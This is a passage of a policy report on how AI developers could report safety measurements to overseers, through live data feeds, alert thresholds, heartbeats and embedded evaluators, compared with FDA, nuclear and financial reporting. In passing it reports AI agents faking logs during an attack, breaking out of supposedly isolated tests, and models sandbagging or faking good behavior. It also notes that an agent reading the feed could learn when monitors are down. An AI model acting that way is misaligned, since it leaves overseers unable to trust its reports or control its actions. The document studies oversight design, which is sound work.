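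## Subscriptions to live measurements: lessons from network monitoring and control engineering

Under all the rules and proposals so far, someone at the developer has to write a report or a notice. With a subscription, the developer's systems would automatically send chosen measurements to the overseer, at set intervals or when they changed. Network engineers have a standard for this, and control engineers have worked out how much accuracy improves when measurements are sent on a trigger instead of a schedule. No AI overseer is publicly known to have such a feed.

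### How a network subscription works

The traditional way to monitor a large network is polling, in which a central computer repeatedly requests readings from each device. *Subscription to YANG Notifications for Datastore Updates* (Clemm and Voit, 2019) explains that polling is slow and wastes effort when little changes, and that requests often get lost when the network is under stress, which is when operators most need the data.

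Their alternative, YANG-Push, is an Internet Engineering Task Force standard. YANG is a language for describing a device's settings and readings. A recipient chooses some readings and the device keeps sending them. In a periodic subscription, the recipient sets how often the device sends updates and the reference time from which it counts the intervals.

In an on-change subscription, the device sends an update when a reading changes. The recipient can ask for a full copy of the data at the start and set a dampening period to prevent too many messages. The device sends the first change at once, then waits until the period ends before sending another update.

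*Subscription to YANG Notifications* (Voit, 2019) describes the messages that report a subscription's status to its recipient. A device that suspends a subscription because it can't keep up must notify the recipient and give a reason, then notify it again when the subscription resumes. These messages can't be filtered out. Some devices can also replay old records from a log.

The next table translates these features into a feed from an AI developer.

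| Feature | Use in a feed from a developer to an overseer |
|---|---|
| Period | The rate of harmful outputs arrives every hour |
| On-change update | A message arrives when an internal model gets a new permission |
| Dampening period | After one message, the next on-change update comes at least an hour later |
| Initial full copy | The overseer receives a list of all internal models, their permissions and their safeguards |
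| Suspension notice | The developer's monitoring system is overloaded, so updates have stopped |
| Replay | After an incident, the overseer receives the hourly counts for the previous month |

The initial copy matters because a problem may have started before the subscription. Suppose an overseer had subscribed in June 2025, a month after the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters began. If it had received only changes, it would have learned nothing about the gap until someone turned the filters back on in April 2026. With a full copy, it could have seen the gap on the day it subscribed, provided Anthropic's systems correctly recorded the filters as off.

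An hourly message could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4127 |
| Hour covered | 14:00 to 15:00 UTC |
| Model and classifier versions | Model B, classifier 12 |
| Responses checked | 200,000 of 1,000,000 |
| Responses flagged as harmful | 240 (0.12%) |
| Highest five-minute rate | 0.31% |
| Agent runs | 41,000 |
| Unauthorized actions | 6 attempted, 0 completed |
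| Data missing | No |
| Records withheld | 3, for confidentiality |

The sequence number reveals lost messages. The classifier version matters because a new classifier can change the reported rate even if the model's behavior has not changed.

### Where an overseer would need stricter rules

Network operators usually own the devices they monitor, or at least have no reason to distrust them, so some features of the standard would work poorly for an overseer.

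Dampening can hide the worst part of a failure. Suppose the dampening period is one hour. At 10:00 the rate of harmful outputs crosses its limit, and the overseer gets an alert. The rate falls, jumps to 5 percent at 10:25, and is back to normal by 10:50. The next message, at 11:00, contains only the normal rate. Under YANG-Push the device sends a value even if it changed and changed back, so the overseer would know that the rate had changed, but not that it had reached 5 percent. Including the highest rate since the last message in each new message would fix this.

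Each subscription also has a single dampening period that covers everything in it. If a noisy rate and a count of break-ins share a subscription, a message about the rate could delay news of a break-in by almost an hour. The overseer should put the break-in count in a separate subscription with no dampening.

Devices must silently leave out any data that the recipient isn't authorized to see. This makes sense on a network, but an overseer needs to know when a developer is withholding something. Voit's standard partly addresses this by counting the records that the device did not send, but the count doesn't separate records withheld for lack of permission from those the recipient chose to filter out.

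A device can also refuse a subscription and suggest a longer interval between reports or a smaller selection of data. A developer could use this option to avoid inconvenient requests, so a legal duty to report would need to set the minimum contents of the reports.

On-change updates work best for readings that rarely change. Clemm and Voit note that a device may not offer them for a reading that keeps changing slightly, such as a temperature that moves by a tenth of a degree. A rate of harmful outputs also changes slightly every hour, so the developer would have to limit updates to times when the rate had moved by a set amount. Control engineers have studied how to choose that amount.

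### What a threshold gains over a schedule

If an overseer receives a figure and then hears nothing for a week, its best guess is usually that the figure hasn't changed. Its error is the difference between the current value and the last reported one. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) analyzes an equivalent problem, in which a quantity drifts at random and a controller resets it to zero, just as a report resets the overseer's error to zero.

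They model the drift as a Wiener process, a random walk in continuous time. In suitable units, the expected squared error grows by 1 per unit of time, so at time t after a report it equals t. If reports come at a fixed interval h, the mean squared error is

(1/h) ∫₀ʰ t dt = h/2.

Now suppose the developer reports whenever the error reaches a in either direction. The squared error is then a², and since it grows on average as fast as time passes, the mean interval between reports is also a². Between reports, the error x is most likely to be near zero and never exceeds a. Its probability density is a triangle, (a − |x|)/a², which gives a mean squared error of

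∫ x²(a − |x|)/a² dx from −a to a = a²/6.

The two methods send the same number of messages on average when h equals a². The threshold method's error is then h/6, a third of the schedule's h/2.

Suppose a model's score for resisting jailbreaks drifts with a standard deviation of one point after a day. Reports every nine days give a mean squared error of 4.5, so the overseer's latest figure is typically off by about 2.1 points (the square root). Reporting after every three-point change also produces a report every nine days on average, but the typical error is 1.2 points and the error never exceeds three. A fixed schedule would need a report every three days to match that average accuracy.

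Åström and Bernhardsson also compare their threshold with ordinary periodic control, which applies a steady correction between samples, and find that the threshold does better by a factor of 4.7. The factor of three is the relevant one here because only the timing differs in that comparison.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer measures the quantity continuously and truthfully.
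- The quantity drifts at random, and is equally likely to rise or fall.
- Reports arrive instantly and never get lost.
- Only the average number of messages matters, even if many come at once.

Very frequent measurement is nearly as good as continuous measurement. By their correction for periodic checks, hourly measurement in the jailbreak example would raise the mean squared error from 1.5 to about 1.53. Daily measurement would raise it to 2.25, still half the schedule's error. But if the developer runs the test only every nine days, it can't notice a three-point change between tests, and the advantage largely disappears.

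The advantage also holds beyond pure random drift. Åström and Bernhardsson find that it is larger for unstable systems, where deviations tend to grow, especially when the intervals between samples are long. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) extends the result to a class of more complicated systems. Real systems also need a minimum time between messages, which dampening provides. *Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems* finds that a threshold can still beat a schedule when such a minimum applies.

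None of these models describes a sudden failure like Grok's. A threshold should do even better on that kind of failure, because the overseer gets a message at the next measurement instead of waiting for a reporting date. It would do worse on a failure that stayed just below the threshold, because the overseer would never get a message.

### The cost of false alarms

A common way to set a limit is to take the normal value and add three standard deviations, known as a three-sigma limit. If hourly readings vary according to a bell curve, chance alone will push one above the limit 0.135 percent of the time. Over the 2,184 hours of a quarter, one metric therefore gives

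2,184 × 0.00135 ≈ 3 false alerts a quarter.

Fifty such metrics would give about 147, or more than one every day.

In the sample message above, suppose the normal rate is 0.1 percent. The developer would expect 200 flagged responses among the 200,000 it checked, with a standard deviation of about 14. The limit is therefore 242, and the 240 flagged responses don't quite cause an alert.

Real metrics can produce more false alerts than the bell curve predicts. If a developer checks only 1,000 responses an hour at the same normal rate, it expects one harmful response an hour, and the three-sigma limit is about four. The chance of five or more is 0.37 percent, which gives eight false alerts a quarter instead of three. Harmful requests may also be more common at certain times of day, so the developer would need to compare each hour with the same hour on other days.

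A persistence rule reduces false alerts by requiring several high readings in a row. If the rule requires two, the chance of a false alert falls to 0.00135², and fifty metrics would produce about 0.2 false alerts a quarter, or one every fifteen months. This assumes that readings in consecutive hours are independent. If one high reading is followed by another 30 percent of the time, the fifty metrics would produce about 31 false alerts a quarter.

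The rule also slows detection, especially of small changes. The table gives the average time to an alert after a rate rises permanently, again assuming independent hours.

| Rise in the rate | One high reading | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 44 hours | 82 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The delay hardly matters for a large failure, but for a small one the rule makes an hourly feed about as slow as a quarterly report. A periodic average is better at showing a small but lasting rise, so an overseer has good reason to keep both kinds of reporting.

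Another option is to raise the limit to four standard deviations, which would produce about 3.5 false alerts a quarter across fifty metrics. The higher limit takes about as long as the persistence rule to detect a rise of three standard deviations, and can also catch a severe failure that lasts only an hour.

When a rate hovers around its limit, the alert keeps starting and stopping. If each hour's reading has an even chance of being above the limit, the overseer gets about six new alerts a day. Engineers avoid this by using separate thresholds for starting and ending an alert. If an alert starts at three standard deviations above normal and ends only when a reading falls below one standard deviation above normal, the same hovering rate would end the alert by chance only about once every two days.

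This doesn't delay the first alert, and the alert usually ends within an hour or two of the rate returning to normal. The main drawback is that if a second failure begins while the first alert is still open, the overseer would get no new alert unless the developer also had to report any new peak.

### Silence and heartbeats

When a monitor reports only after a measurement passes a threshold, silence normally means that the measurement hasn't moved far, but it could also mean that the connection has failed or someone has switched off the monitor. A regular message, called a heartbeat, shows that the channel still works. Periodic updates serve this purpose in YANG-Push, because a device must send them even if it has no data the recipient is allowed to see. On-change subscriptions have no equivalent and rely on the network connection itself to reveal a break.

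Suppose the developer sends a heartbeat every hour and the overseer raises an alarm when one is missing. If the channel fails at a random moment, the overseer finds out half an hour later on average. But if 1 percent of messages get lost for ordinary reasons, this rule causes about 22 false alarms a quarter. Waiting for three missing heartbeats in a row almost eliminates false alarms but increases the average delay to two and a half hours.

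A heartbeat shows that messages are getting through, but the reported rate could stay at 0.1 percent even if the classifier were broken. To check the classifier, the overseer needs to send staged violations through it. In the sample message, the developer monitors a fifth of its traffic, so if the overseer sent 500 staged violations in one hour, about 100 would be in the monitored share and the count should rise by seven times its normal variation. If the count barely moved, the classifier would need repair.

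### Safety cases tied to measurements

The safety-case updates in the previous section depend on the developer noticing that its argument no longer holds. In a dynamic safety case, the developer attaches a measurement, called a safety performance indicator, to each important claim and sets a limit for it in advance. When the indicator crosses its limit, the developer has to re-examine the claim.

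| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a major cyberattack alone | Score on a set of hacking tasks | Above 40% |
| Monitors catch agents that try to leave a test | Share of 200 staged attempts caught each week | Below 90% |
| Cybersecurity tests have no internet access | Outside addresses contacted during tests | Above 0 |

The figures are invented, but the claim in the last row is the one Anthropic got wrong. The count of outside connections should have been zero, so the first connection would have shown that the claim was false, probably in January. An indicator that should always be zero also avoids most of the false-alarm problem, because it has no normal variation to separate from a real failure.

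Most other claims are harder to measure because a model may be sandbagging or faking good behavior. An indicator also cannot detect a failure that nobody considered, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The idea is also at an early stage for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for further research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment, and on what regulators and other outsiders should do to review them. A developer could already send an overseer a few indicators like the one for internet access before anyone has answered these questions.

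### What embedded evaluators can see

The closest existing arrangement to a live feed is embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside a developer. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

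OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None is checking whether the company follows its safety commitments.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Limits |
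|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one very large training run | A second assessment, of monitoring, isn't final |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months |
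| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of tests for alignment | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's work at OpenAI comes closest to live measurement, because it includes records from the system that monitors a training run for misalignment. But METR will only sample those records, and the agreement covers only that run. METR had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyze internal incidents.

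Employee-level access resembles polling. An evaluator can look at a log when she thinks of it, but no arrangement announced so far sends her alerts from it. She is most likely to miss a reading when she is busy with something else. However, she can ask an engineer why a test had internet access, or notice a problem that nobody had chosen to measure, which a feed can't do.

Embedded evaluation also doesn't have to be timed to model releases. In its June 2026 progress report, METR argued that repeated assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risks than one assessment per public release. A feed of live measurements could help evaluators decide when to repeat an assessment.

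### Confidentiality, security and staff

Developers worry about trade secrets. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, and that information a company considers valuable can also be relevant to a model's risks. Hourly counts reveal less than transcripts or source code, but the total number of responses still shows how fast a business is growing, and a list of internal models shows how far along the next model is. The overseer could receive such figures confidentially and publish only quarterly totals.

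A feed could also help attackers. Someone who knew that a monitor was offline, or which violations it missed, would know when and how to misuse the model. An agent that could read the feed might learn this too. The developer should therefore send data outward over a connection that nobody can use to log in to its systems, and its agents should have no access to the feed.

The overseer needs people to read the messages. If five developers each reported fifty metrics with a three-sigma alert limit, they would produce about 740 false alerts a quarter. At an hour per alert, checking them would be more than a full-time job for one person. A four-sigma limit would reduce the number of false alerts to about 17 a quarter, which even a small office could manage.

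A small oversight team can't realistically read every record by hand. A security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His company sells security services, but the concern is reasonable. A feed with few false alarms would direct the team to the records most worth reading.

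### Who controls the sensor

The hardest problem is that the developer runs the measuring system and chooses the classifier, the share of traffic to monitor and the alert threshold. The mathematical advantage of a threshold depends on truthful measurement at the source, and faster reporting does not correct wrong measurements.

The sensor can also be wrong without anyone at the company lying. Agents faked logs during the Hugging Face attack, and a feed based on those logs could have reassured an overseer while the attack was under way.

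An overseer can't easily check the reported rate of a rare event by reading a small sample. Suppose a developer reports that 0.06 percent of responses are harmful when the true rate is 0.12 percent. In a random sample of 2,000 responses, the overseer would expect about one harmful response at the reported rate and two at the true rate, which is too small a difference to show which is correct. In a sample of 100,000, it would expect 60 or 120, a clear difference. But reading that many responses would require another classifier, which the overseer would also have to trust.

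Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking by staging violations, inspecting the classifier and comparing the feed with the underlying logs. Their independence would then matter greatly, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

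When Apollo Research evaluates OpenAI, it can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to attest. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, a log kept outside OpenAI's control would let Apollo confirm it without asking the company.

METR's access at Anthropic looks broad enough for a small trial of live reporting. Anthropic could send METR three measurements: outside connections from tests that are supposed to be isolated, changes to the permissions of internal models, and an hourly signal from each monitor to show that it is running. None of these requires customer data or details of a model's architecture, which METR isn't allowed to see. Neither organization has announced such a trial.

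## Medicines and nuclear power: two systems that use both forms

For decades, American drug makers have sent both prompt notices and periodic reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and nuclear plant operators have sent both to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The evidence on how often companies report late is better for drugs. The NRC is the better example of how to use the reports, because it adjusts its inspections based on the figures it receives and keeps its own inspectors at every plant.

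### The 15-day alert for medicines

The FDA's *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014) explains that an approved drug reaches more people than it did in clinical trials, and in different settings. Reports made after approval can therefore reveal risks that the trials missed.

*Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to tell the FDA within 15 calendar days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, hospitalization, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if it isn't listed on the drug's current label, or if it is more severe or more specific than the reaction listed there. For example, if a label lists only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.

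The 15 days start when the company first receives the information. The company generally has to report the reaction whether or not it believes the drug was responsible, so it can't postpone the deadline by debating the cause. A reaction in a study done after approval needs an alert only if the company sees a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The company then investigates and sends anything new within another 15 days. By contrast, California's deception category requires an AI developer to judge whether an incident demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

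Firms that only pack or distribute a drug can pass reports of serious adverse events to the manufacturer within five days instead of reporting to the FDA, as long as they record the dates. A similar rule could cover cloud companies that sell access to another developer's model, since their customers may notice a failure first.

An AI regulator could also adopt the "unexpected" test by treating a model's system card as its label. Failures not listed in the card would need a quick notice, while listed ones could wait for the periodic report. But developers write their own system cards, whereas the FDA approves drug labels, so a developer could list every conceivable failure and then claim that nothing was unexpected.

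### What the periodic report adds

Reactions that don't qualify for an alert go into a periodic report, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that. The table assumes that a reaction happens at a random time and that the company hears of it immediately and takes the full time allowed to report it.

| Report | Due | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
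| Quarterly | 30 days after the quarter ends | 76 days | 121 days |
| Annual | 60 days after the anniversary of approval | 243 days | 425 days |

The alert covers new and deadly reactions, for which waits this long would be unacceptable. The periodic report includes the known and minor reactions, an analysis of the alerts sent during the period, and a record of what the company has done about them.

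A periodic report can reveal a pattern that no single case shows. Suppose 200,000 people take a drug, and about 40 of them each quarter have a mild rash that the label already lists, but one quarter the number rises to 80. None of the 80 cases needs an alert, but chance would normally move the total by only about six (√40), so something has probably changed, possibly because of a bad batch.

This reasoning depends on knowing how many people took the drug. The periodic benefit-risk evaluation report, an international format that the FDA accepts in place of its own, includes estimates of that number. It also combines new data with what the company already knew and weighs the drug's risks against its benefits. A series of alerts can't provide this overall assessment because each alert describes one patient.

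The FDA can put a company back on quarterly reports, for instance after approving a major change to a drug. It can also withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report, but that penalty is so severe that it is hard to use when a report on a valuable medicine is only a few days late.

### How often companies report late

Each drug report states when the reaction happened and when the company heard about it, so researchers can measure how promptly companies report. They could not do this with the minimum information that California requires from AI developers.

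Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events*, examined about 1.6 million reports that fell under the 15-day rule between 2004 and 2014. About 10 percent arrived late. Reports of fatal reactions were more likely to be late than other reports. Companies may have delayed some of these to do extra checking, but the rule allows them to check after they report.

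Device makers have 30 days to report most deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) analyzed about 4.4 million first reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

| When the report arrived | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
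| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

About 16 percent of the reports with usable dates were late, and two-thirds of those were more than five months late. Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports, so a regulator could reduce late reporting a lot by pursuing a few companies.

Both studies probably understate the problem because they rely on the dates companies entered and can't count events that companies never reported. Still, most reports arrived on time, which suggests that a fixed deadline works reasonably well when the regulator can see both dates.

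The FDA's experience with summaries is more discouraging. Its alternative summary reporting program let some device makers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This saved work, but the summaries did not appear in the public database that doctors and researchers used. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that companies had sent at least 1.1 million reports this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA ended the program that year and released the old records.

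Replacing individual reports with summaries makes sense for common, minor events. It went wrong here because people who looked at the public data could not tell that most cases were recorded elsewhere.

### Nuclear plants report within hours

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets three deadlines.

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
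| One hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's safety limits under a special exemption |
| Four hours | The protection system shuts down a running reactor unexpectedly, or the operator plans a news release about a safety event |
| Eight hours | An important safety barrier is seriously degraded, a fault could have stopped a safety system from working, or the plant loses much of its ability to communicate with the outside |

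The four-hour deadline starts when the event occurs. This is reasonable for a reactor shutdown because operators notice it immediately, but it would be unreasonable for most AI incidents. Operators who discover a hidden fault later must still report it if it occurred within the previous three years.

Several of these triggers would be useful for AI. Operators must report a near miss, in which a fault "could have" disabled a safety system, even if the system was never needed. The rule sensibly exempts the failure of a single component if a working backup in the same system could have done its job. Operators must also report a loss of communications, which is much like a missing heartbeat in a live feed.

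The news-release trigger also applies when the operator notifies another government agency. If Australia had had such a rule, OpenAI would have had to tell the AI Safety Institute within four hours of emailing Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. The institute actually heard nine days after that email.

During an event, the operator must keep the NRC informed as conditions worsen and report any plant behavior it doesn't understand. In the more serious emergencies, it must also switch on a live data link to the NRC within an hour. An AI developer could similarly provide a live feed of detailed data only during an incident.

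The NRC says it needs immediate reports because it may have to act to protect the public or answer the public's questions. Reports that serve neither purpose waste time, and the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) removed some reports of little safety significance. The industry wanted to go further, and in 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned to abolish the notices for non-emergency events (Sieracki, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*). The Commission agreed in 2021 to consider changes, but ruled out having NRC inspectors gather the information instead. In 2024 the NRC's staff proposed dropping some of the events that trigger notices, but the four- and eight-hour notices were still in the rules in July 2026.

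### One unplanned shutdown

Besides the immediate notice, an operator has to send a written report within 60 days that explains the cause, the consequences for safety and the repairs. Every quarter it also sends a set of performance indicators. One of them counts unplanned shutdowns over the past four quarters, adjusted to 7,000 hours of operation (about 80 percent of a year):

indicator = unplanned shutdowns × 7,000 / hours of operation.

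The NRC colors the result green up to 3, white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A white result leads to an extra inspection of what went wrong and whether the operator has fixed it. Yellow and red results lead to larger inspections, and in the worst cases the NRC can keep the plant closed.

Suppose a reactor has run for 8,000 hours over the past four quarters, with unplanned shutdowns in October and December. At 10 a.m. on March 3, a faulty valve causes a third.

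| Date | What the NRC learns |
|---|---|
| March 3, by 2 p.m. | The reactor has shut down unexpectedly |
| Later on March 3 | Any worsening, and anything the operator doesn't understand |
| April | The indicator is 2.6, which is green |
| By May 2 | The valve failed because of poor maintenance, and the operator has changed its procedures |

If a fourth shutdown happens in May and the hours stay the same, the indicator reported in July will be 3.5, which is white. The NRC will then send inspectors to look for a common cause, even if each of the four shutdowns was minor and had a satisfactory explanation.

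The three reports cover the same event but serve different purposes. The phone call comes in time for the NRC to respond, the written report comes after the operator has had time to find the cause, and the indicator shows whether shutdowns are becoming too frequent. The EU's Code of Practice similarly splits an incident report into stages but has no equivalent of the indicator.

### Indicators that are nearly always green

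The shutdown indicator is slow to turn white. For a reactor like the one above, it does so only after four unplanned shutdowns within four quarters. If shutdowns are independent and average 0.6 a year, the chance of that is about 0.3 percent. If something goes wrong and the average triples to 1.8, the chance is still only 11 percent, so the indicator would stay green about nine times out of ten.

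Other indicators change color even less often. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a paper by the agency's staff, finds that the yearly number of indicators worse than green was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. All of those in the later period involved disruptions to a plant's operation, which inspectors follow up individually anyway. So for ten years, the indicators for other subjects, such as radiation protection, never prompted extra inspection.

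The staff's explanation is that the plants have become safer, and evidence from outside the color bands supports this. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half as many per year as in 2000–2004, despite a slight rise by 2024. Events that brought a plant measurably closer to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 percent. Shutdowns are hard to hide and leave little room for interpretation, so the improvement is probably real. But limits that suited the plants of 2000 can be too generous for those of 2026. The NRC could have kept the indicators useful by tightening the limits as performance improved.

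The NRC staff considered replacing the indicators but dropped the idea after the industry pointed out that the NRC already had access to plant data. The staff turned instead to reducing inspections, and the Commission approved most of the plan on March 25 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Together with earlier and related changes, the plan cuts routine inspection by 38 percent, which would take a typical two-reactor site from about 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

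The staff cut the separate inspection that checked whether operators' indicator data was correct and moved its important parts into other inspections. It had found very few violations, most of them errors in handling and reporting data. Cutting the separate check seems tolerable for a count of shutdowns, since inspectors at the plant will know about every one, but it would be a bad idea for a rate of harmful outputs that depends on the developer's own classifier.

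NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the changes "right-size" oversight. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns more generally that the current overhaul of the NRC should not reduce public confidence in its independence. The Commission has said that it could restore inspections if safety declines significantly, but to notice a decline it needs measurements that don't depend on how much it inspects. The number of minor violations reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered, so a drop in violations can reflect fewer inspections.

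### What AI regulators could copy

The FDA requires less frequent reports as it gains experience with a drug, but frontier models rarely stay in use long enough for that. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5 in June 2026 and another for Mythos 5.1 in September, so a schedule that relaxed after three years with the same model would never relax. A regulator could instead allow longer intervals for developers whose reports had proved accurate. Like the FDA, it could return them to quarterly reports after a major change. The leading developers might never leave the quarterly schedule, which would be reasonable while they keep changing their models so quickly.

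The NRC sets the consequences of nuclear indicators in advance, but most of the AI reports in the previous sections have no preset consequence. A developer could tell California that its monitors had become much worse at catching agents that leave their tests, and the law doesn't specify what the state should do next. A regulator could announce that it will inspect a developer's monitoring system within a month if the monitors catch fewer than 90 percent of staged attempts in a quarter. The developer would then know what to expect, and a busy regulator would find it harder to ignore a bad figure. The limit should become stricter as monitors improve, because otherwise every developer will eventually be rated green.

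Resident inspectors are the hardest part to copy and probably the most valuable. The NRC stations at least two at every plant, and the recent cuts did not change that minimum. They watch the plant daily, so they can learn of problems the operator hasn't reported. Six METR employees now have similar access at Anthropic, but the company invited them, and nobody has to replace them if the arrangement ends. Placing two government inspectors at each of five developers would require ten people, plus specialists to support them.

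Inspectors can also be inconsistent. The NRC's regions once differed widely in how many minor violations they recorded, most of all in 2013, and the agency had to retrain inspectors to apply the same standard. Inspectors of AI systems would agree even less on what counts as a violation.

### Proposals for adverse-event reporting in AI

Two groups have described how the medical system might be adapted for AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, covering medicines, vehicles, aviation and cybersecurity. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of a few clearly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and other companies could report less serious harm voluntarily.

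They worry mainly that a broad duty would overwhelm regulators with poor reports. They propose widening the definition later, as the FDA did with its Sentinel monitoring program. They also want to protect companies that report promptly and honestly, unless the company was willfully negligent. One model is aviation, where pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system can avoid some penalties from the aviation regulator.

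Gailmard and colleagues argue that a company has less discretion when it reports an actual event than when it periodically assesses its own risks. That is true of drug reactions and reactor shutdowns. In the AI incidents of 2026, however, companies and officials still had discretion, because the definition of an incident required them to decide whether a break-in with little visible damage was serious enough. Defining incidents by what the agent did would remove much of that discretion.

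*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes similar recommendations. Governor Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Three people worked on both the report and the paper by Gailmard and colleagues, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation.

The report argues that adverse-event reporting is cheaper than other kinds of regulation, because companies pay only when something happens and the government mostly waits for reports. It also cites an estimate that running the new federal system for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years. Both can be right if the AI reporting system stays narrow, with perhaps a few dozen serious notices a year.

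Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that even mandatory systems suffer from under-reporting, citing vaccine reactions as an example. They suggest that regulators might excuse developers from some reports if they do enough verifiable testing before release. This is their weakest idea, because reports from actual use are most valuable for failures that tests miss, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the exemption would remove some of those reports.

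They also recommend sharing reports with the agencies that know the subject, and anonymized findings with other developers. Gailmard and colleagues would also open anonymized data to the public, citing a group of academics who identified some drug reactions sooner than the FDA did alone. California's filings are confidential, so they would give outside researchers no data to analyze.

### Where the comparison breaks down

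A drug's chemical composition stays the same for years, so reports about it all concern the same product. A developer can change an AI model's instructions in an afternoon, so reports made a month apart may describe different systems, which makes it harder to collect enough cases to see a pattern. Each report therefore needs to identify the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools, much as a drug report includes the lot number. Self-driving cars may be a closer comparison, since their software also changes often. According to Gailmard and colleagues, developers of self-driving cars must send accident data to the federal road safety agency within one day.

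AI also has no agreed unit of use like the 7,000 hours in the shutdown indicator. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second figure makes the problem look more than 2,500 times rarer, mainly because most of the extra transcripts came from activities where a break-in was unlikely. Gailmard and colleagues recognize that a regulator can't turn a number of incidents into a level of risk without figures for use. Drug regulators often have the same problem, but they can at least estimate how many patients took a medicine. An AI regulator could choose a unit such as 100,000 hours of agent activity with internet access. The choice would be partly arbitrary, but it would let the regulator compare one quarter with the next.

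Doctors investigate whether a drug caused a reaction by noting whether the symptoms went away when the patient stopped taking it, and whether they came back when the patient started again. This method is standard, and the FDA's form includes it. AI has no standard method yet for investigating incidents. A company and its critics can look at the same logs and disagree about whether the model misunderstood its instructions, ignored them, or did what a badly designed test encouraged it to do. Anthropic changed its answer to this question within two months.

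A doctor may be unable to give a patient a dangerous drug again, but an AI developer can put a copy of the model back in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one instruction or tool at a time. The results are not conclusive, because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and the developer may be unable to recreate the outside website or server. They still provide far more evidence than a doctor gets from one patient. Regulators could require developers to include these tests in the follow-up report for every serious incident, with the number of repetitions and how often the model did the same thing again.

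## Company reports to investors: evidence on the cost of reporting more often

The drug and nuclear systems show how prompt notices and periodic reports can work together, but they provide little evidence on whether frequent reporting changes a company's decisions. Financial reporting provides better evidence. The United States and the United Kingdom have both changed how often companies must report to investors, and economists who compared what companies did before and after found conflicting results.

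### The annual report, the quarterly report and Form 8-K

American public companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) lists the contents of a 10-Q as the quarter's results, management's discussion of them, updates on risks, and certifications of the company's internal controls. The 10-Q is due 40 days after the quarter ends, or 45 for smaller companies.

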